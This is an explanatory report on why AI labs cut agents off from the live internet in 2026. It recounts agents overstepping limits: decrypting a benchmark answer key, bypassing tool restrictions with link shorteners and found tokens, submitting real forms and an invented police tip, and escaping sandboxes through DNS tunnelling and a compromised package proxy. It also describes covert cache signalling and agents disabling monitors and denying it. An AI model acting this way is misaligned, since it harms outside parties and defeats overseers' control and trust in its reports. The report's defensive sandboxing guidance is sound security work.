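A company that takes its coding agents offline is mainly protecting its own code and data. AI laboratories also want to stop agents from finding published answers to a test, because the score then no longer shows whether the agent has the skill being tested, and from acting on real websites without permission. Unauthorized actions prompted the biggest changes. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic extended its cutoff of live internet access to all its internal evaluations, and on 23 October OpenAI announced that it trains its most capable models on a stored copy of the web.

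### Looking up the answer

Test designers often publish their questions so that others can check the results, and the answers tend to end up online too. An agent can find them without trying to cheat, because searching for the wording of a difficult question may return the test itself.

For *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, tested search agents on three sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. For about 3% of the questions, agents found the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the leak raised the overall score by only 0.03 × 15 = 0.45 points. The true effect may be larger,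 since answers also appear on other sites.

Blocking known answer pages works less well against a model that deliberately looks for the answer key. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had come across leaked answers to nine of the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. On two more questions, Claude guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key.

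Coding benchmarks are more exposed, because many of them take their tasks from public projects whose complete fixes are on GitHub. Suppose a model can solve a share s of the tasks by itself and finds a published fix for a share f of the rest:

score = s + f × (1 − s)

A model that solves 50% of the tasks on its own and never looks up a fix scores 50%. A weaker model that solves 40% on its own and finds fixes for 30% of the rest scores 58%, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order.

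A blocklist like the one in *BeyondSWE* covers only the copies of the fix that its designers know about. Even a sealed sandbox can contain the answer. In 2025, researchers at Meta reported that agents on SWE-bench, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, could read later fixes in the project's Git history.

Copying answers found online can do more damage in training than in testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If copying an answer earns the same reward as working it out, the model learns to copy. A model rewarded for getting around obstacles learns to do that too. The Tribune reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions.

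### What agents did on real websites

In the incidents Anthropic reported on 9 October, Claude also worked around restrictions. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't finish a task as given and looked for another way instead of stopping. Claude's use of a flaw in a university's server to complete a calculation fits this description.

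Several cases involved forms. An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and it submitted the real form. In another test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to stop before the final submission, but Claude submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

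Other cases involved data the public must pay to see. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings that a local government's property map sends to every browser, then used them to query the map's server directly. Several models also used link shorteners to get around a limit on the length of web addresses, which Anthropic had put on some page-reading tools to block unwanted actions, including prompt injection.

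In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It sent the police a tip from an invented witness who remembered seeing someone near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic reads the record as showing that Claude was making up sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it did little harm. But the case suggests that instructions are a weak safeguard, because nobody can list in advance every action an agent shouldn't take on randomly chosen sites.

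The company was also slow to notice, and a review that comes months later can inform the victim but not prevent the incident. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, a delay the police department called unacceptable. One of the earlier cybersecurity incidents took even longer to find. According to The Next Web, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't learn of it until August, when it was searching about 481 million records of model activity.

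Anthropic has discontinued some public evaluations and moved others offline. It has also updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe actions. In Anthropic's tests, the new checks blocked every reported case, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because Anthropic already knew those cases and could design the checks around them. The company plans to keep the restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

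Outside testers have had similar accidents. On 29 July, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about a hacking exercise in which OpenAI's models could reach the public internet, although the models had been told they couldn't. The exercise's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real domain.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI turned off internet access for only some of its training and testing tasks. In July, agents in one of its tests hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded. It stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release.

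OpenAI then required stronger isolation and closer monitoring. It designed the new network controls so that a single compromised program can't open a route to the internet. Automated monitors examine what models do with tools and alert staff to a likely breach. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

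These measures didn't prevent a second escape. In a statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said it had removed live web access from frontier training (training of its most advanced models) and built an "offline world" of stored pages before the escape. A model found a way out of this offline world on 20 September. Some press accounts instead present the offline world as OpenAI's response to the escape.

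Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that a model got answers from a public chatbot by hiding questions in DNS lookups, a form of DNS tunnelling. The sandbox blocked the model's direct requests to search engines but didn't filter these lookups.

Staff received a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first answer, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. But the model kept working for almost two and a half hours before someone stopped it, far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August. OpenAI abandoned that model's training run and paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

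During the pause, OpenAI gave its own models the source code of its research systems and had them attack its defences, using hundreds of billions of tokens. The models found previously unknown software flaws and escaped from virtual machines, but they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. In one experiment, two agents in separate sandboxes on the same server had no network or shared files, but still exchanged a secret key through the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One agent removed chosen data from the cache, and the other read the message by timing how long that data took to load. OpenAI considers most such channels slow and hard to use, and it has added checks for them.

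Monitoring also has weaknesses, because agents can interfere with it. In early October, two OpenAI agents did so during ordinary internal programming tasks. One turned off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its monitor and then denied it. OpenAI concluded that the agents had taken normal coding instructions as permission to do this.

Working offline keeps agents away from other people's sites and also makes them easier to monitor. Any connection an offline agent makes to the outside is a fault, so software can block it without judging its purpose, whereas a monitor of agents on the live web has to judge which of millions of requests are legitimate.

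### What agents can learn from a stored web

OpenAI's offline world contains a search index, copies of web pages and a message board, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet*. Inside it, agents can search, browse, use applications and work with other agents. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that they still have browsers and coding tools but may communicate only with authorized agents.

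OpenAI hasn't explained the training procedure in detail, but a simple task in such an environment could work like this:

1. The model receives a question, such as which Starlette release removed `on_startup`.
2. It sends a query to the internal index, which returns stored results.
3. It opens a stored page, perhaps finds that the page covers an older version, and searches again.
4. It gives an answer, and software compares the answer with a known one.
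5. Training makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely.

A stored web can be better than the live one for training and testing. In reinforcement learning, a model typically attempts the same task many times. If the Starlette website changes between attempts, an answer that earned a reward earlier could now be wrong. With stored pages, every attempt starts from the same evidence, so differences in score come from the model. Developers can also remove pages that contain the answers to their tests, if they can find them all.

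A stored page can't handle a submitted form, because a server has to check the entry, save it and return the next page. Developers must write software that imitates the server, including its error messages. A failure in such a simulation is also much safer offline. If the practice copy of the government form had failed in a sealed environment, the research model could not have submitted the real one.

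| What the agent practises | What a stored web can provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | An index with repeatable results | Pages that no crawler has stored |
| Reading and comparing sources | Real pages, including their mistakes | Anything published since the copy |
| Using forms and applications | Simulated sites that record each action | Sites that nobody has simulated, and people who respond |
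| Recovering from problems | Errors that the developers build in | The failures and design changes of live sites |

OpenAI's offline search for ChatGPT has similar gaps, but they may matter less in training, because developers can choose questions that the stored pages answer. A model trained on such questions may learn to assume that an answer always exists, whereas a good agent on the live web sometimes has to conclude that the information isn't there.

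The lack of consequences is harder to fix. An agent can practise cancelling an order on a simulated shop, and the software can penalize it for cancelling the wrong one. But the simulation includes only the consequences that its developers thought of. The agent can submit an invented witness statement without a police officer having to read it, or send 400 requests in a minute without a shop owner complaining. Developers can add penalties for such behaviour once they know about it, but they usually find out only after it has happened on a real site.

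### Is live access unnecessary?

Engadget reports that OpenAI claims the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". This could mean that training can continue without live access, or that the resulting models are just as good. The first is plausible, since OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October. Showing the second would require comparing models trained each way, and the reports of the announcement don't describe such a comparison. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* notes that nobody yet knows how well the approach will work compared with the open internet.

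IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports OpenAI's view that live access is useful for teaching models to browse, but gives a capable, misaligned agent (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) a chance to affect outside systems. OpenAI has therefore judged that the risk currently outweighs the benefit. It says the policy will last until better safeguards justify broader access, but hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

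The small effect of search in *OWE-Bench* and *BeyondSWE* supports the claim only indirectly. Those experiments compared finished models with and without a search tool, so they can't show how well a model would search if it had never practised on live sites. They do suggest that being worse at live search would do little harm on most engineering tasks. The harm could be much greater for agents like OpenAI's Dots, which browse the web and operate applications for their users.

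A laboratory could measure the difference by training two copies of a small model on the same tasks, one with stored pages and the other with live ones. It would then test both on live sites under close supervision. A small model would be less dangerous than a frontier one, but the results might not apply to larger models. If the copy trained offline did as well as the other on unfamiliar sites, OpenAI's claim would be much more convincing.

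Some evaluations do need the live web, such as tests of whether an agent can find this morning's train disruptions or behave properly on a site whose design changed yesterday. Such tests may be a small share of the total, but they resemble what many customers will use the agent for.

### How far can a laboratory disconnect?

An OpenAI security engineer who posts anonymously argues that isolation is difficult even when everyone agrees on it. According to UNN's summary, this is because training needs access to many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test environments. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* adds that the engineer still considers the problem solvable.

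The number of environments matters because one mistake can be enough. If each environment independently has a 0.1% chance of a misconfiguration that leaves a connection open, the chance of at least one such mistake among 2,000 environments is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A central barrier around all the environments, like the firewall that backs up a sandbox, reduces this risk because a researcher's mistake then leaves a connection open only if the barrier also fails. The barrier needs careful checking too, since a hole in it affects every environment.

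Air-gapping is a stricter measure that physically separates a data centre from the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research teams would more or less have to work inside the data centres. He considers this a huge overhead and doubts that the security benefit would justify it if only one company did it.

OpenAI's researchers still run experiments remotely, and only the models are confined to an offline environment, according to Clubic. An agent that escapes its sandbox could still target the researchers' connection. An air gap would probably have stopped the September escape, because no name lookup could have left the building. It would not have stopped the two agents from communicating through a processor's cache, because they were on the same machine.

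Adler's qualification that the company would be acting alone matters because much of the disadvantage comes from falling behind competitors whose researchers can work from anywhere. If all the leading laboratories accepted the same rule, each would still face slower research, but none would fall behind the others because of it. Air-gapping is therefore easier to defend as a shared standard than as one company's policy, at least for the models most capable of hacking.

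### Do offline tests predict behaviour online?

Laboratories test models partly to find out how they will behave with customers, who mostly use them on the live web. Offline tests can show whether a model obeys a clear instruction, such as to stop before the last step of a form. They are less likely to reveal behaviour that depends on the oddities of a real site. Several of Anthropic's incidents began with such oddities, including an error on a university's server and access tokens in a public map's settings. A simulation would have included these details only if its designer had thought of them.

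Developers can now copy those situations into offline tests, so future models will face them before release. Each known incident improves the tests, but new kinds of incident will still tend to appear on live sites first. If laboratories stop training and testing models on live sites, customers may be the first to see these new kinds of incident.

Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out by testing. If a model completes 10,000 independent offline runs without an unauthorized action, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a product with a million sessions a day could have about 300 such actions daily, even if the offline runs resembled real use perfectly.

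A model may also behave differently if it believes nothing around it is real. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack in a hacking exercise once it concluded that the target was real, which suggests this belief can affect what a model does. Training offline might strengthen the belief, because every site the model had ever acted on would have been a copy. In testing, a model that recognizes a simulation might instead behave more carefully than it would with a customer, which would make its test results look too good.

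Laboratories can narrow this gap without returning to the open web. They can run real websites, with staff who respond to what the agent submits, and ask other site owners for permission to test. An agent on such a site would face outages, changed pages and human replies, while any damage would fall on people who had agreed to the risk. An ordinary allowlist would restrict the agent's sandbox to those sites. These tests would cover far fewer sites than the live web offers, so they suit a final check before release better than large-scale training.

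## What if the package repository itself is compromised?

The controlled repository may be the only machine an otherwise offline agent can contact. If the repository is a pull-through proxy, which fetches packages from public registries on request, it has its own internet connection. An agent that takes control of the proxy can use that connection. The sandbox's firewall won't block this, because the agent's own traffic still goes only to the repository.

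### A bridge between the sandbox and the internet

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that a program that takes over a destination on its allowlist can connect to everything that destination can. In the Starlette upgrade, a policy that permits only the company's repository blocks an unfamiliar blog. But an agent that controlled the repository could make it fetch the blog or send the company's code there.

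A package proxy is also harder to secure than a network proxy like Squid, which checks a name against a list and relays data. The package proxy checks logins, interprets the package formats of many programming languages, stores files and offers administration pages, and any of this code can contain flaws. JFrog lists several flaws dated 12 August 2026 alone in Artifactory, its widely used repository program. Yet companies often rely on such programs as a barrier. VMware, which makes data centre software, says it is common to use one as a gateway to the internet.

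Whoever controls the repository can also change what other people install from it, except where a lockfile's checksums would expose the change.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory to fetch packages so that agents in its research environment could install them without contacting public registries. In July 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests compromised this shared repository, reached the internet and broke into outside systems, including parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the breach the next day.

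The tests ran without the safeguards of released products, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the test environment, according to its technical report. Operators who keep a pull-through proxy can reduce the danger in several ways.

### Limiting the proxy's own connections

GitLab recommends letting the proxy connect only to the registries it serves. For a repository of Python packages, those addresses are pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org. An agent that controlled the proxy could then download any public Python package but couldn't reach Hugging Face or an attacker's server. This restriction also stops the agent from publishing packages to PyPI, which accepts uploads at a separate address. npm uses one address for both downloads and uploads, so the operator would also have to restrict the type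 of request.

The rule belongs on a separate firewall, because an intruder who gains the proxy's administrator account could change any rule stored there. OpenAI's new controls are meant to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

How hard it is to restrict the repository's internet access depends on how many languages it supports. PHP's installer, for example, normally gets package files from GitHub, so a proxy that serves PHP projects needs access to a site where almost anyone can store data. The repository software may also need internet access for itself. JFrog's *Allowlisted URLs and Air-Gapped Environment Considerations* lists three JFrog addresses for operators to permit. Operators who allow no internet access have to load the resources by hand.

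### Blocking everything except downloads

GitLab recommends blocking the sandbox from opening the repository's administration pages, changing its configuration or renewing login tokens, because a program that installs packages has no reason to do any of these. The operator can put a small web server in front of the repository to pass on only requests for package lists and files, while staff administer the repository over a different network. GitLab also advises operators to protect any internal service that an untrusted sandbox can contact as if that service were on the public internet.

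The operator has to test these rules with each installer. npm's security check, for example, sends a list of packages in a POST request, so a rule that permits only GET would disable it.

Blocking some of a repository's functions leaves agents less code to attack, but the code that handles downloads can have flaws too. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt its Artifactory repository, blocked known vulnerable functions and restricted which requests agents could make. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents got back onto the internet early the next day. The rebuilt repository could still connect to the internet, so this failure isn't evidence against limiting a repository's connections.

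The OpenAI incident shows the limits of fast patching, which JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) calls the leading factor in security. JFrog points out that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But agents had first used the repository to reach the internet on 26 May, and OpenAI opened a security incident only on 5 July, so nobody was working on a patch for those 40 days. JFrog adds that updates take more effort when a company runs the repository itself, as OpenAI did, than on the hosted service JFrog sells.

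### Keeping agents out of shared storage

Agents in OpenAI's separate tests also used the repository's storage to exchange information, so a discovery by one could help the others. JFrog warns that a single leftover upload credential is enough to let agents use a repository as shared memory. Agents that only install packages don't need upload rights, so the operator can remove those rights with little downside.

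An agent without upload rights can still change what a pull-through proxy stores, because the proxy saves a file whenever someone requests a package it doesn't have. Other agents may be able to detect the change. The operator can prevent this by giving each sandbox its own storage. If the packages for one task take up 2 GB, separate copies for 1,000 sandboxes take up 2 TB, and the proxies download the same files 1,000 times. Filling one store in advance and making it read-only avoids the duplication, but agents then can't install packages that aren't already in it.

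Each sandbox should also have its own login. Many sandboxes at OpenAI shared a login, which the company removed from new research work after the outage. With individual logins, staff can tell from the log which sandbox made a request, and they can cut off one agent without stopping the rest. The operator needs software to issue and cancel the logins, possibly thousands a day.

A company may also want to keep its agents' repository separate from the one its developers use. Agents in OpenAI's tests replaced a trusted container image in the repository's cache, though OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the replacement. With a second repository, the company would have a second program to patch and monitor.

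### Watching for unusual traffic

Ordinary build machines produce uniform traffic, with short connections, small downloads and mostly successful requests. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, runs of requests for missing packages, and any use of the administration pages.

With agents, a request for a missing package is a weaker warning sign than a request for an administration page. Models invent some package names, so many requests for missing packages will be innocent. An invented name can't explain a request for an administration page, so software can stop the sandbox immediately, without waiting for a person.

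OpenAI is adding decoys for the same reason. A decoy could be a fake password that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. The company is also building a tool that can stop all evaluations of a given type at once.

Staff must also be willing to stop the work. An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's responders to agents that were misusing the repository, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had already noticed unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who led the July response didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which also examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked,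 because OpenAI refined it with the incident in mind.

### Requiring more than one failure

Under OpenAI's August 2026 requirement, one compromised program must not be able to open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. The requirement also covers supporting services, such as a package repository. The principle is older than AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a guide to connecting sensitive networks with less trusted ones, recommends designing the connection so that the failure of one component doesn't compromise the protected side.

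An operator can test for this by tracing every route out of the sandbox and counting the programs an intruder would have to defeat on each. If the sandbox can contact the repository and the repository can contact the whole internet, the intruder only has to defeat the repository. A separately managed firewall behind the repository adds a second program to defeat.

The second barrier helps most if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose the repository and the firewall each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

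0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

But if both share an administrator password, the firewall might fail in 10% of the cases where the repository fails. The chance that both fail is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Using separate accounts and different software can therefore matter as much as having a second barrier.

For high-risk work, OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. It forbids both direct and indirect internet access, but agents may use a service that supplies stored web content when a task needs it. OpenAI says the new security standards were very costly and delayed its research. In mid-August, much of the training and testing of Astra, then an unreleased model, was still on hold until staff could move it to the new environment. A company with only a few kinds of coding task would have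 much less to move.

### Importing packages one way

The operator can also cut the repository's internet connection and bring packages in separately. JFrog's *No Internet?* describes an arrangement with two repositories, one that can reach the internet and one on the internal network. For the Starlette upgrade, it could work like this:

1. Staff list the packages the project needs, including Starlette 1.0 and httpx, and install them on an outside machine with the same operating system and Python version as the sandbox.
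2. The outer repository keeps every file that the installation downloads, including indirect dependencies.
3. Staff check the files and export them to a portable disk.
4. Someone connects the disk to the inner repository and imports the files, and the agent installs from there.

The June 2026 edition of Australia's official rules (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) requires staff to scan manually imported data for malicious and active content and to quarantine anything that fails until someone has reviewed it. Active content is material that can run, which includes almost every software package. A general scanner might therefore flag everything, so the operator needs checks designed for packages.

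A data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction, can replace the disk. It can deliver packages as often as the operator likes, and malicious code on the inside can't send anything back through it. But a malicious package gets in as easily as a good one, and the Australian guide warns against relying on a diode without other checks.

"One-way" can mean something weaker in product manuals. In JFrog's *One Way Network Access*, the inner repository can connect to outside systems, but they can't connect to it. Packages arrive sooner than by disk, but each connection also carries requests out, so an intruder could use it to send data. The operator can limit the inner repository to contacting the outer one, but if both run the same program, a flaw that gives an agent control of the inner repository may also work on the outer one.

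Strictly one-way import delays updates. With a weekly import, a new release waits 3.5 days on average and at most 7. If the operator also excludes releases less than a week old, the wait is between 7 and 14 days. Urgent security fixes need an extra import. Someone also has to carry the agents' requests for missing packages out of the offline environment, but this gives that person a chance to spot package names the agents made up.

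### Proxy, one-way import or fixed image?

| Design | What an agent gains if it controls the repository | Packages available | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-through proxy | The proxy's internet connection and influence over what others install | Any public package, on request | Little for packages, but constant patching and monitoring of the proxy |
| Mirror filled by one-way import | Influence over what others install, but no route to the internet | Whatever staff have imported | Regular imports, checks and requests for missing packages |
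| Fixed image | Nothing, because there is no repository | Whatever the builder included | A new image for every change |

OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent, recommends a mirror that holds only the packages agents need and has no outbound connection, even through a proxy. According to its *Agent Sandboxing*, a compromised registry would then make the agent fail instead of letting it escape. This would keep the agent off the internet, but it could still tamper with packages that others install, so the mirror also needs read-only storage and separate logins.

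An operator can also combine a repository with a fixed image. Elastic, a search software company, supplies the registry for its add-on packages as an image that already contains them, and offers a smaller version with only the most common ones. An operator could do the same with Python packages by starting a small registry beside each sandbox and deleting both afterwards. Agents could then install optional packages such as httpx without a shared service or an internet connection.

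A fixed image doesn't correct flaws in the sandbox. OpenAI's later report shows that agents also gained control of a virtual machine that hosted a sandbox, although The Stack, a technology news site, had concluded from OpenAI's early statements that the sandbox design was not the problem. When one of these agents tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it then got out through the repository. A fixed image behind the same controls would have removed that route.

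### An old mistake or a new kind of intruder?

The incident can look like an ordinary failure of separation. The security firm Luta Security observes that only a single vulnerable package proxy separated the model from the internet. Many sandboxes shared a login, and staff let the tests continue after early warnings. A skilled human attacker inside the sandbox could have exploited the same weaknesses, and the Australian guide had warned against a single point of failure years earlier. OpenAI says basic measures such as isolation and limited privileges remain vital.

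OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" about what capable agents can do. The agents found flaws that the repository's developer didn't know about, and they kept working without human direction. JFrog puts the computing time for the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, or about 340 years on a single GPU. Few companies would expect an attack on an internal package server to use that much computing time.

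Running many agents also makes rare discoveries likely, just as repeated attempts make a prompt injection likely to succeed. If the agents share storage, one that finds a way out can pass the method to the rest.

Both explanations seem right. OpenAI attributes incidents at two outside testing companies to test configurations and controls together with the models' advancing capabilities. The design mistake was familiar, but capable agents make it much more likely that someone will find and exploit it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not present its August safeguards as a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, and that it had also judged Astra a critical cybersecurity risk.

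An ordinary coding agent is much less likely to attack its repository. In a test OpenAI created after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. But that result is preliminary, and OpenAI makes the product. The result also doesn't cover an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions, and such an agent has the same access to the repository as any other.
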